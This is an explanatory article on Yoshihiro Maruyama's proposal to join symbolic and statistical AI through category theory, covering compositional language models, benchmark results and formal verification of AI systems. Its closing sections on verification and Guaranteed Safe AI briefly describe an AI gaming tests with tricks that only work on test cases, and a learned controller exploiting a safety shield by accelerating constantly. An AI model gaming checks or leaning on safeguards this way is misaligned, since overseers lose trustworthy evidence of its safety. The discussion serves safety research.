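# Yoshihiro Maruyama's categorical AI: joining symbolic and statistical AI through category theory

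## Maruyama's case for joining symbolic and statistical AI

Categorical artificial intelligence is a proposal for AI systems that both learn from data and reason by explicit rules. It uses category theory, a mathematics of structure and composition, to join the two. The Japanese logician and philosopher Yoshihiro Maruyama developed it in papers from 2019 onwards. He argues that such systems would be easier to verify and explain than neural networks, and less likely to pick up prejudice from their training data.

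Maruyama's field is categorical duality, a topic within category theory, and he also writes on the philosophy of science. His *Extremely Brief CV* lists degrees from Kyoto and Oxford and posts at Kyoto, the Australian National University and Nagoya. He was back at Kyoto by July 2026, when he published *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2026).

### Two kinds of AI and the mathematics between them

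Symbolic AI reasons with explicit symbols and rules. In an expert system for medical diagnosis, specialists write rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease", and the program chains them until it reaches a conclusion. Anyone can read the rules and retrace the chain. Statistical AI learns patterns from data. A neural network that sorts X-ray images starts with no rules about disease, and training on thousands of labelled images adjusts its numerical parameters until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the patterns it learns, and it can be hard to explain its answers. Maruyama calls any system that combines the two approaches Integrated AI. Categorical AI is Integrated AI that uses category theory to describe and join its parts.

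A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g runs from B to C, they compose into a single arrow from A to C, written g∘f. Each object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. The grouping of a chain of arrows makes no difference, so h∘(g∘f) equals (h∘g)∘f. Maruyama, in *Categorical Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from logic, where the objects are propositions and the arrows are proofs. A proof from A to B, followed by a proof from B to C, makes a proof from A to C. In computer science, the objects can be data types and the arrows programs. A program that turns text into a number, followed by one that turns a number into yes or no, makes a program that turns text into yes or no.

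A functor maps one category to another while preserving composition and identities. It sends each object A to an object F(A) and each arrow f to an arrow F(f), with F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). A functor links Maruyama's two examples. Logicians have long known how to turn propositions into data types and proofs into programs, so that a chain of deductions becomes the matching chain of programs. The hope for AI is that a functor could likewise carry the structure of a rule system into a learned numerical model.

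### Three papers

In the earliest of the three papers, from the intelligent systems conference ISDA 2019, Maruyama claims that induction, meaning learning from empirical data, needs deduction as well to achieve full intelligence. His example is "quantum linguistics", a theory by the quantum theorist Bob Coecke and colleagues that uses a functor to combine grammar with word meanings learned from text. He treats it as a model of what Integrated AI could be, and applies it to the errors of human judgement studied by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to help explain bias in machines.

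In *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition*, a paper for a 2020 workshop, Maruyama widened the subject from language to cognition in general and almost left out category theory. The pre-proceedings version mentions it only in a few sentences at the end. There Maruyama admits that finding the right mathematical framework for Integrated AI is far from trivial, says he believes category theory could provide it, and suggests that many approaches might fit "under one umbrella, namely Categorical AI, hopefully." The version printed in 2021 has a longer ending, where he also points to software that uses category theory to reason automatically about quantum computation. In that version's abstract he makes a stronger claim, calling the categorical approach "arguably the most promising".

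Maruyama (2021) acted on this hope in *Categorical Artificial Intelligence*, a twelve-page paper presented at the AGI 2021 conference in Palo Alto in October 2021. The paper uses category theory throughout, including for its model of language, its logic for verifying programs and its notation for neural networks. The notation consists of string diagrams, which represent calculations as boxes and wires and follow exact rules. Maruyama compares them to a high-level programming language, with ordinary linear algebra as the assembly code underneath.

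Maruyama's arguments for combining the two kinds of AI changed much less than the mathematics did. He draws on Minsky, Chomsky, Norvig and Kant in the 2020 paper and again in 2021, for much the same purposes. His case has two separate steps. The first is that learning needs rules alongside it, and the second is that category theory should join the two. The four thinkers bear almost entirely on the first.

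### Does learning need help?

Both papers begin with a warning by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues that deep learning's demand for computing power makes progress along current lines unsustainable. This is weak support for Symbolic AI, because the passage Maruyama quotes mentions two remedies, changing deep learning or moving to other machine learning methods, and neither involves a return to explicit rules.

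Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, offers better support for Maruyama's case. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (reprinted in AI Magazine in 1991), Minsky (1990) argued that neural networks reason badly, while logical systems cannot represent the loose, approximate connections that people use to form new hypotheses. He wanted large architectures that combine several kinds of representation, each making up for the failings of the others. He pointed out that the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" calls up a picture of the scene, a script for how giving usually goes, and assumptions about the two people's motives. If one way of handling a problem fails, a mind can switch to another.

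But just before the lines Maruyama quotes, Minsky blames the limits of machine intelligence largely on the search for "unified theories". Later in the essay he adds that anyone who relies on a single unified scheme cannot recover when it fails, and that AI should model itself on biology rather than physics. Maruyama suggests that Minsky never gave his idea a mathematical form because the tools were presumably not available. That seems doubtful, since category theory dates from the middle of the twentieth century by Maruyama's own account, and Minsky had a principled reason not to look for a single mathematics of the mind.

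Maruyama could reply that a functor relates two categories without replacing either, so category theory might connect Minsky's many representations and leave them all in place. This is fair, but it omits what Minsky cared about most, which was how a system manages its representations. A functor guarantees that structure is preserved when moving from one representation to another, but it does not determine when a system should give up on one method and try the next.

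Much of the 2020 paper covers the dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky complained that researchers had begun to count approximating unanalysed data as scientific success. In a later interview, which Maruyama quotes, he imagined feeding endless video of the view from a window into an enormous computer. He said the computer might predict what happens next better than any physics department, but that this would still not be science in the sense used since Galileo. Norvig answered in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that languages are contingent products of evolution and culture, and that probabilistic models seem best suited to describing them.

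Maruyama sees this as an old dispute between rationalists and empiricists, and compares it with the one between Einstein and Bohr over whether chance in quantum physics is fundamental. Bell's theorem refuted certain forms of the realism that Einstein favoured. Maruyama notes that AI has no such theorem, so neither side can claim a proof. In the 2021 paper, he tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the surface of language may be contingent, as Norvig holds, and its depths universal, as Chomsky holds.

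But Norvig's essay doesn't fit the role Maruyama gives it. Norvig agrees with Chomsky that a simple chain of word probabilities cannot capture English. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around", a chain model with n states can't connect the verb to its subject once more than n copies of "ever" separate them. Norvig notes that this objection applies only to chain models. A probabilistic context-free grammar, which attaches probabilities to the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree, avoids it and can still learn from data. Norvig wants a probabilistic model that covers words, syntax, meaning and context together. He adds that any deterministic model is already a probabilistic one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

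Chomsky argued that finite-state probabilistic models could not tell the grammatical "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither had occurred in any speaker's experience. Fernando Pereira showed in 2001 that a model trained on newspaper text rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Norvig repeated the experiment with a cruder model trained on books printed before 1955 and got a factor of about 10,000.

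This shows that one trained model can contain both structure and statistics, so needing structure does not yet mean needing a separate symbolic component. It does not show that learning suffices for intelligence. Chomsky's window argument is about understanding, and is compatible with the computer predicting superbly. It gives a reason to want models that people can explain, but has little bearing on what learning can achieve.

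Maruyama borrows a distinction between mental faculties from Immanuel Kant. Sensibility is the capacity to take in the world, which humans share with animals. Understanding and reason are active, and only rational beings have them. Maruyama matches sensibility with pattern recognition and Statistical AI, matches understanding and reason with rules and Symbolic AI, and infers that human-level intelligence needs both. The inference is shaky because Kant was classifying what a mind does, not the machinery that does it, so one trained network might do both jobs.

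Maruyama concedes that logical means alone, or statistical means alone, might be able to simulate every function of the human mind, in which case the dualism of logic and statistics "may collapse". His example is automated theorem proving, a traditional subject of Symbolic AI, where he already saw some evidence that deep learning was more efficient. This concession is hard to reconcile with the unqualified 2019 claim that induction cannot be enough.

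Maruyama later returned to the stronger view, using mathematics as evidence. In *2023年度 創発的研究支援事業 年次報告書*, an annual report to the Japan Science and Technology Agency for the year to March 2024, he wrote that large language models cope with mechanical programming but do poorly at tasks that need rigorous proof, and that this shows purely statistical AI to be incomplete. This was a reasonable description of the models of 2023, but models now write rigorous proofs, so the observation no longer supports his conclusion. A narrower point still holds, which is that a proof checker that verifies such a proof line by line is a symbolic program.

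One of Maruyama's best arguments for joining the two kinds of AI draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come upon a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it holds. Maruyama assigns discovery to Statistical AI and justification to Symbolic AI, for the practical reason that checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. The argument does not depend on learning having limits, because even a system that is nearly always right benefits from an exact check that takes little computation.

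But it covers less of science than he suggests. One of his examples is a study in *Nature* that drew hypotheses about materials from the statistics of words in past research papers. Deduction cannot confirm that a compound has a predicted property, because somebody has to make the compound and measure it.

### Three levels of integration

If the two kinds of AI are to work together, it matters where they meet. Maruyama distinguishes three levels.

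Task-oriented integration serves only one type of problem. Maruyama gives two examples. In some theorem provers, a learned model proposes candidate proofs and a symbolic program checks them. In safe learning, a deductive analysis of the states a machine can reach helps define the region where it can safely operate while it learns.

In modular integration, the statistical and symbolic parts stay separate but work on many tasks. Coecke's language model is an example. It uses statistics to get vectors for single words, then formal grammar to compose them into sentences.

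Seamless integration does both jobs in a single mechanism. Maruyama's clearest example is the Markov logic network, which attaches a numerical weight to each formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). The weights fix a probability for every possible state of affairs x:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(x) counts the instances of that formula that hold in x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only formula is "friends of smokers smoke", with weight 1.5, and there are two friends, Anna and Bob. A world where they both smoke violates no instance of the rule, so it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as a world where only Anna smokes, which violates one. Exceptions are therefore less probable but still possible, and the weight can be learned from data. As the weight grows without limit, exceptions become impossible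 and the formula behaves like ordinary logic.

Maruyama does not rank seamless systems above modular ones. A modular system may be more useful because each part can directly adopt new results from its own field. He prefers both to integrating symbolic and statistical AI for a single task.

Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic or other symbolic methods, appears in this scheme at the seamless level, under the name neural-symbolic computing. That placement is too narrow, because the field also includes task-oriented systems, such as a neural network that proposes proofs to a checker, and modular ones, such as a neural network that passes its outputs to a separate reasoning program. Integrated AI is broader still, since it includes Markov logic networks, which need no neural network. Categorical AI would then be one of several mathematical approaches to the same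 goal, and the classification gives no particular reason to choose it. Coecke's modular language model is the only listed example built on category theory. In the 2021 paper, Maruyama writes that he had no space to discuss related approaches, so he doesn't make the comparison that would show whether categorical AI is preferable.

### Five features and four objectives

The 2020 paper also sets out what Integrated AI ought to deliver. Maruyama names five features:

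- Verifiability: users can check the system's predictions and classifications.
- Explainability: the system can give the reason for one result rather than another.
- Causality: it can account for causes as well as correlations.
- Unbiasedness: it makes unbiased judgements, or corrects biases learned from real-world data.
- Generality: it leads towards artificial general intelligence, though he allows that this may be too much to ask.

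He words these as requirements: Integrated AI "should allow us" to do these things. He supports some better than others. For verifiability, he can point to the record of symbolic methods, and for unbiasedness, he proposes explicit rules that override what a system has learned from bad data. He describes no mechanism for causality. Many symbolic systems contain no causal knowledge, so adding rules to a network is not by itself enough to establish what causes what.

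A year later Maruyama replaced the five features with four objectives for Categorical AI. The first is the structural integration of Symbolic and Statistical AI, on which the others depend. The second is ethical AI, using rules to correct learned bias. The third is verifiable AI for science, with the division of labour between discovery and justification. Explainability is still among the problems he wants to solve but is not a separate objective, and causality no longer appears.

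The fourth objective, to strengthen the unity of science while keeping its plurality, is new to the list but was an old ambition of Maruyama's. Kyoto University's page *Yoshihiro Maruyama*, on his research post there from 2015 to 2020, describes a plan for a "Categorical Unified Science" that would restore a single picture of the world to a fragmented system of knowledge. In the 2021 paper, Maruyama gives a more urgent reason for pursuing unity. He argues that fragmented science could lead to fragmented technology, which could lead to disasters as grave as an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence. He offers no evidence for either link. The fourth objective also extends well beyond AI engineering, and a working system could meet the first three without it.

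## Combining grammar with word vectors

Maruyama's main worked example is the language model that Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark proposed in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010). At the time, computational linguists had two ways of handling meaning. Methods based on logic could compute the meaning of a sentence from its parts, but the result was only "true" or "false". Methods based on text statistics could measure how close two words are in meaning, but had no good way to get from words to sentences. The 2010 model joins the two through compositionality, the principle that the parts of a whole and the way they combine determine its meaning.

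### From words to a sentence

A word vector records how often other words tend to appear near a given word. Suppose "dog" occurs near "eat" 6 times, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times. Its vector over those three context words is (6, 5, 7). "Cat" would have a similar vector, since cats also eat, sleep and run. To compare two words, one takes the inner product of their vectors by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

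The grammar is a pregroup, an algebra of grammatical types devised by the mathematician Joachim Lambek. A noun has type n and a declarative sentence has type s. Each type also has a left adjoint and a right adjoint, written nˡ and nʳ, and each adjoint cancels the type from one side only:

nˡ n → 1 and n nʳ → 1

Here 1 is the empty type. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, so it needs a noun on its left and another on its right to make a sentence. "Dogs chase cats" reduces in two steps:

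n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

A string is grammatical if its types reduce to s. The types of "Dogs cats chase", n n (nʳ s nˡ), reduce only to n s nˡ, so it is ungrammatical. *Concrete Sentence Spaces for Compositional Distributional Models of Meaning* (2011) notes that the method does not depend on pregroups, though their structure is close to that of vector spaces.

The method works because pregroups and vector spaces have a similar structure. Both let one put objects side by side, and both have an operation that cancels an object against its adjoint. Types placed side by side form a string, while vector spaces form a tensor product, a larger space with one coordinate for every pair of coordinates from the originals. Maruyama describes the link as a functor from grammar to meaning. It sends n to a space N of noun meanings, s to a space S of sentence meanings, and the verb type to N⊗S⊗N. It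 turns each cancellation in the grammar into an inner product between the verb and a noun.

Coecke and colleagues built the link slightly differently, by pairing every vector space with a grammatical type. They did this because left and right adjoints are the same in vector spaces alone, which would allow words to change places.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the calculation. Let S have one dimension, so that the meaning of a sentence is a single number, which one can read as how plausible the sentence is. Let dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and let "chase" be this matrix:

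| | Object: dog | Object: cat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: dog | 0 | 0.9 |
| Subject: cat | 0.1 | 0 |

For a subject v, a verb matrix C and an object w, the score is Σᵢⱼ vᵢ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ. "Dogs chase cats" selects the entry in row 1, column 2, and scores 0.9, while "Cats chase dogs" selects the entry in row 2, column 1, and scores 0.1. A method that adds a vector for each word gives both sentences the same result, dog + chase + cat, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

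The grammar assigns the subject to the rows and the object to the columns. The gap between 0.9 and 0.1 comes entirely from the matrix, which must be learned from data. If both entries were 0.5, the grammar would still be right, but the model would give the two sentences the same score.

Coecke and colleagues define the meanings of some words by hand. In a sentence space with one dimension for "true" and another for "false", they make "not" a matrix that swaps the two, while "does" passes meanings along unchanged. All sentence meanings lie in the same space S, so one can compare "John likes Mary" with "John does not like Mary" even though their grammar differs. An earlier proposal by Clark and Stephen Pulman could compare only sentences with the same structure.

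### String diagrams and the completeness theorem

In a string diagram of "dogs chase cats", each word is a triangle with one wire for each part of its type. The nouns have one wire each and the verb has three. The verb's outer wires bend round to join the nouns' wires, and these two connections represent the two inner products. The verb's middle wire runs to the bottom of the diagram and carries the meaning of the sentence.

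Boxes in a diagram can follow one another along a wire, which is sequential composition (∘), or stand side by side, which is parallel composition (⊗). The interchange law connects the two:

(g₁ ⊗ g₂) ∘ (f₁ ⊗ f₂) = (g₁ ∘ f₁) ⊗ (g₂ ∘ f₂)

On the left of the equation, both f boxes act side by side, followed by both g boxes. On the right, each wire goes through its own f and then its own g, and the two wires are placed side by side. Proving this for matrices takes a calculation with indices, but diagrams need no proof because both sides are the same drawing of two wires with two boxes on each. Another rule allows one to pull a bent wire straight, which simplifies the tangled diagram for "John does not like Mary" to the diagram for "John likes Mary" with a single "not" box on the sentence wire.

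Coecke and colleagues cite a completeness theorem for monoidal categories, which are categories with parallel composition. The theorem is that an equation follows from the axioms if and only if it can be derived with diagrams. Maruyama states a version for linear algebra, in which the derivable equations are exactly those that hold in vector space models. Correct reasoning with diagrams can therefore derive every generally valid equation and no false ones.

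The theorem concerns equations that hold whatever numbers the boxes contain. It doesn't show that the numbers are right, so a model can satisfy every equation and still produce false or harmful output. For example, if someone swapped the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the matrix for "chase", every law of the diagrams would still hold, but the model would rate cats chasing dogs as the more plausible event.

### The 2011 experiment

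Coecke and colleagues left the practical work for later. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011) carried it out in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, using the British National Corpus. They used 2,000 context words, so each transitive verb has a matrix of four million entries.

To fill in the matrix for a verb, they found each subject-object pair it occurred with, multiplied every entry of the subject's vector by every entry of the object's, and added up the results over all occurrences. In their example, "show" occurs twice, once with the subject "table" and the object "result", and once with the subject "map" and the object "location". The weights on the context word "far" are 6.6 for "table", 7 for "result", 5.6 for "map" and 5.9 for "location". The matrix entry that pairs "far" with itself is therefore 6.6 × 7 + 5.6 × 5.9 = 79.24. Because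 the matrix has entries for pairs of context words rather than particular nouns, it can also be used to score pairs of nouns that never occurred with the verb.

The task was to tell apart the senses of ambiguous verbs. "The table showed the result" is close in meaning to "the table expressed the result", but not to "the table pictured the result". With a map and a location it is the other way round. There were 200 pairs of sentences, and 25 people rated how similar the verbs were in context, on a scale from 1 to 7. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh then calculated the rank correlation between each method's similarity scores and the human ratings:

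| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Adding the word vectors | 0.05 |
| Comparing the verbs alone, ignoring the nouns | 0.16 |
| Multiplying the word vectors entry by entry | 0.17 |
| Categorical model | 0.21 |
| Agreement among the human raters | 0.62 |

The categorical model scored highest, but it was only 0.05 ahead of a method that ignored the nouns and well below the human ceiling. On an older test with intransitive verbs, it tied with entry-by-entry multiplication at 0.17. In the transitive-verb task, both sentences in a pair had the same subject and object, so no method had to tell dogs chasing cats from cats chasing dogs, the kind of distinction the model is best suited to making. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh acknowledged that the existing experiments did not directly measure sensitivity to syntax.

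### From sentences to stories

The 2010 model cannot join one sentence to the next. Its successor, DisCoCirc, represents each character in a story as a wire and each sentence as an operation on the wires of the characters it mentions. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes such circuits for English and Urdu. It also reports the suggestion that they are partly independent of language, since they leave out much of what is specific to each language's grammar and style.

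Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, ran this model on H1-1, a 20-qubit quantum computer made by Quantinuum, where most of them worked. In their stories, people walk, turn and follow one another, and the task is to determine whether two of them end up going the same way. Each person is a qubit and each verb is a small circuit with adjustable settings. Quantum systems combine by the tensor product, so a quantum computer can run these circuits directly, while the computation needed to simulate them exactly on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of people. The researchers did not work out how long a story must be before the quantum computer becomes the more efficient choice.

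Duneau and colleagues trained the circuits by simulation on stories with up to 8 people, then assembled the same parts into longer stories. When people could walk in only two directions, the model answered every simulated story correctly, up to 20 people. On H1-1, its accuracy did not drop significantly in stories of up to 30 people. With four directions, its accuracy stayed above 80% in exact simulations of up to 20 people. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), an LSTM (an older type) and GPT-4 all scored around 50% on the larger simulated stories, which is no better than guessing.

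The researchers warn in an appendix that no fair direct comparison is possible. They had built facts into their own model, for instance that a right turn and a left turn cancel out. They had also replaced every name with "person", while the networks had to learn 30 names. The comparison is also weak because the transformer got only about two thirds of its training stories right, so it had hardly learned the task that it then failed to extend. GPT-4 received 50 stories at a time and did no better than chance even on the shortest ones, which suggests a problem with the set-up. The experiment is good evidence that correctly connected parts can keep working in longer texts, but it provides little evidence about how the approach compares with language models.

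It also gives an example of an error that the completeness theorem cannot rule out. The model learned a slightly inaccurate operation for "turns around". Thirty turns should leave a person facing the original way, but in the model they had about the same effect as one.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) used a more varied set of stories, in which people move between places and pick things up, with questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" It compared simulated quantum circuits with small neural networks connected in the same way. On the main test of longer stories, both got roughly 90 to 97% right in training and 70 to 80% on the test set. When the test used new combinations of familiar words, the quantum version did better, and one of the neural versions did no better than chance. Building the grammar into a model evidently does not ensure that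 what it learns will apply to new texts.

### Do statistical models ignore grammar?

Maruyama's argument for adding grammar starts from the claim that the standard statistical model of language leaves it out. His example is the bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and discards their order. The claim is true of that model, but it was already a poor description of the field in 2021. Maruyama's own paper mentions BERT and GPT-3, which are both transformers. A transformer adds information about position to each word's vector, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" are different inputs from the start. It then uses a mechanism called attention to update each vector with information from the others.

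A model can use word order without working out who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked inside four models that had learned only to predict words, all small by current standards: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that means the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). People took the roles into account when judging how similar the sentences were. In the models, the overall similarity between sentences followed syntax rather than roles, although some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) tracked the roles reliably. This is nearly the opposite of Maruyama's complaint, since these models represented grammatical form more strongly than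 roles.

Other tests ask a system to translate sentences into logical formulas. In a benchmark called COGS, the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten (*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, 2026). *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that 18 of the 21 categories in COGS only put new words into known structures. A newer benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 categories of new structures. These include deeper nesting than in the training data, as well as relative clauses and questions that the training data lacks.

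Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compares several systems on SLOG. AM-Parser is the nearest to the 2010 model in spirit: a neural network gives each word a type, and hand-written rules combine the types. Wei's own system learns its rules of combination from data, though it trains on parses that use 24 grammatical types chosen in advance. T5 and LLaMA are language models with no explicit grammar. These are their accuracies in per cent:

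| System | All 17 categories | Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | Relative clauses like "the girl that Emma gave the cake to" | Questions like "What did a mouse award to a girl?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser | 70.8 | 99.5 | 0 | 29.4 |
| Wei's system | 67.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| T5 | 40.6 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| LLaMA | 40.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.6 |

The two systems with explicit structure do better overall, and their lead is largest on deep nesting, because a rule that works at depth 3 works just as well at depth 12. But AM-Parser fails completely on relative clauses that its rules cannot express, and T5 beats both structured systems on one type of question.

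The T5 and LLaMA scores date from 2023, and Wei tested no newer language model. Models that now write rigorous proofs must handle a lot of nesting, so they probably would not score zero. Researchers still disagree about how reliable current models are. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) calls large language models unreliable on new combinations of familiar parts. The title of *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) makes a more hopeful claim for models that work inside a harness, meaning software that organises their work. Scoring can also understate a model's ability. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) notes that most tests in the COGS family require an exact match, so they mark "q and p" wrong where the answer key has "p and q". SLOG's scoring allows for such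 reordering.

### What an explicit grammar still offers

One advantage is that this approach handles depth reliably, within the constructions that the grammar covers. That limit matters because Duneau thinks English is probably "not quite compositional", given idioms and words whose meaning depends on context. For this reason, the 2025 study used only a simple fragment of English, and Duneau still had to build the circuits partly by hand.

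The other advantage is that people can examine the model's parts. When accuracy fell on longer stories, Duneau tested fragments of the trained quantum model's circuit and found that the model was answering something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" It therefore tended to answer wrongly when someone else was there, which happens more often in a long story. Denning and colleagues found role information in ordinary transformers too, but they had to search the attention heads for it, whereas each part of Duneau's circuit corresponds to a word in the story.

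## Verification, bias correction and ethical rules

Verification has the clearest mechanism of the benefits that Maruyama promises. A learned system proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks it. Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. The learned system's mistakes are acceptable as long as the checker rejects them.

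### Proposing and checking

This pattern had its clearest success in mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was too long for anyone to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

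Connecting the model to the Lean proof checker takes no category theory. The model writes text in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. Lean does treat propositions as types and proofs as programs, which is the correspondence behind Maruyama's examples of categories. But that is how the checker works internally, and it would check a proof written by a person in the same way.

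Checkers can also work on physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, describes certificates for machines that a neural network controls. One kind, a Lyapunov function, gives each state of the machine a number that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step then, under mild conditions, the machine settles into the resting state. For example, if a controller halves its error x at each step, the function x² is a certificate, because its next value, x²/4, is smaller unless x is already 0. For a complicated controller, engineers can train a second network to find the function, and the checker only has to confirm that the function's value falls at every step.

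In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, also points out that an AI system that learns to pass tests may find a trick that works only on the test cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

A checker only shows that an answer meets its specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The Riemann hypothesis has a short specification, which mathematicians can compare with the original conjecture. In other fields, writing the specification can be the hardest part.

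### Floyd-Hoare logic and the pedestrian

To verify language systems, Maruyama recommends categorical Floyd-Hoare logic, though he gives it only one sentence. Floyd-Hoare logic is a method of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification. It puts a condition before a program and another after it:

{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

This means that if x is at least 0 before the program runs, y is at least 1 afterwards. The proof replaces y in the final condition with x + 1, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1, or equivalently x ≥ 0. A second program, z := 2y, takes y ≥ 1 to z ≥ 2. The first program's final condition is the second's starting condition, so the two compose, and running them in order takes x ≥ 0 to z ≥ 2. Conditions therefore behave like the objects of a category, and verified programs like its arrows.

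Maruyama cites the version by Gaboardi, Katsumata and colleagues (2020) in *Graded Hoare Logic and its Categorical Semantics*. They attach a grade to each program, such as a limit on the probability that the final condition fails. In their example, a program draws two numbers from the standard normal distribution and keeps the larger. Each number exceeds 2 with probability at most 0.025. The grades add up, so the result exceeds 2 with probability at most 0.05. Grades can also track running time or privacy loss, and category theory provides a single framework for all of these.

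The general framework also exposed a hidden assumption in the usual rule for "if" statements. Some of these logics compare two runs of a program, which may disagree on a yes-or-no test. The test then has four possible outcomes, and the rule can fail. Gaboardi and colleagues repaired the rule by adding a condition. This work is useful for the theory of programs, but it does not provide the facts needed for a proof about a neural network. The figure of 0.025 comes from a known distribution, and nobody has a comparable formula for the images a car's camera will record.

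The conditions themselves are a more basic problem. Suppose one wants to prove this about a self-driving car:

{the image shows a pedestrian} action := controller(image) {action = brake}

The controller receives only pixel values, perhaps a million of them. Nobody knows how to write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. With such a formula, there would be no need to train a network to recognise pedestrians. Replacing the precondition with "the detector reports a pedestrian" might give a statement that can be proved, but the proof would only establish that the car brakes when the detector does report one, and the detector might miss a person in the road.

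Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, accepts this division of labour. Logic guarantees that if rain always makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining, whatever "wet" means. But Platzer uses a neural network to judge from an image whether the road is wet.

Platzer's own method puts a shield around the learned controller. Engineers prove which actions are safe, and a monitor intervenes when the controller chooses an unsafe one. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the shield must brake before an obstacle is that close. Speed and distance are easy to put into a formula, although the sensors still have to detect the obstacle. A shield can also interfere with learning. Platzer warns that a car might learn to accelerate all the time because the shield will always brake for it.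 This approach combines symbolic and statistical AI through a logic of motion and control, without a categorical framework.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more complete scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model is necessary because most safety requirements concern outcomes. Without one, a verifier could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that its advice never injures anyone.

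A specification can use neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, so "pedestrian" could appear in a logical formula. The guarantee is then only as good as the network's ability to recognize the concept. "Harm" is a harder concept because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

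Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the guarantee can account for the model's errors, even if the world is too complex to model accurately. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, so a guarantee that accounts for these errors may be too weak to be useful.

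They also argue that an AI system can only carry out dangerous, complicated plans if the world is predictable enough to plan in, and that if it is, an accurate world model must be possible. But they need a model that people can inspect, and the argument doesn't show that such a model is possible. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and verifying safety for all of them. That makes the model simpler, but a system that must be safe whatever people do may be able to do very little. Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others see and criticise them.

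Dalrymple pursued these ideas in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine learning team, because general models were gaining the necessary skills faster than Dalrymple had expected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, has moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where formal verification has worked before. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew aboard. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

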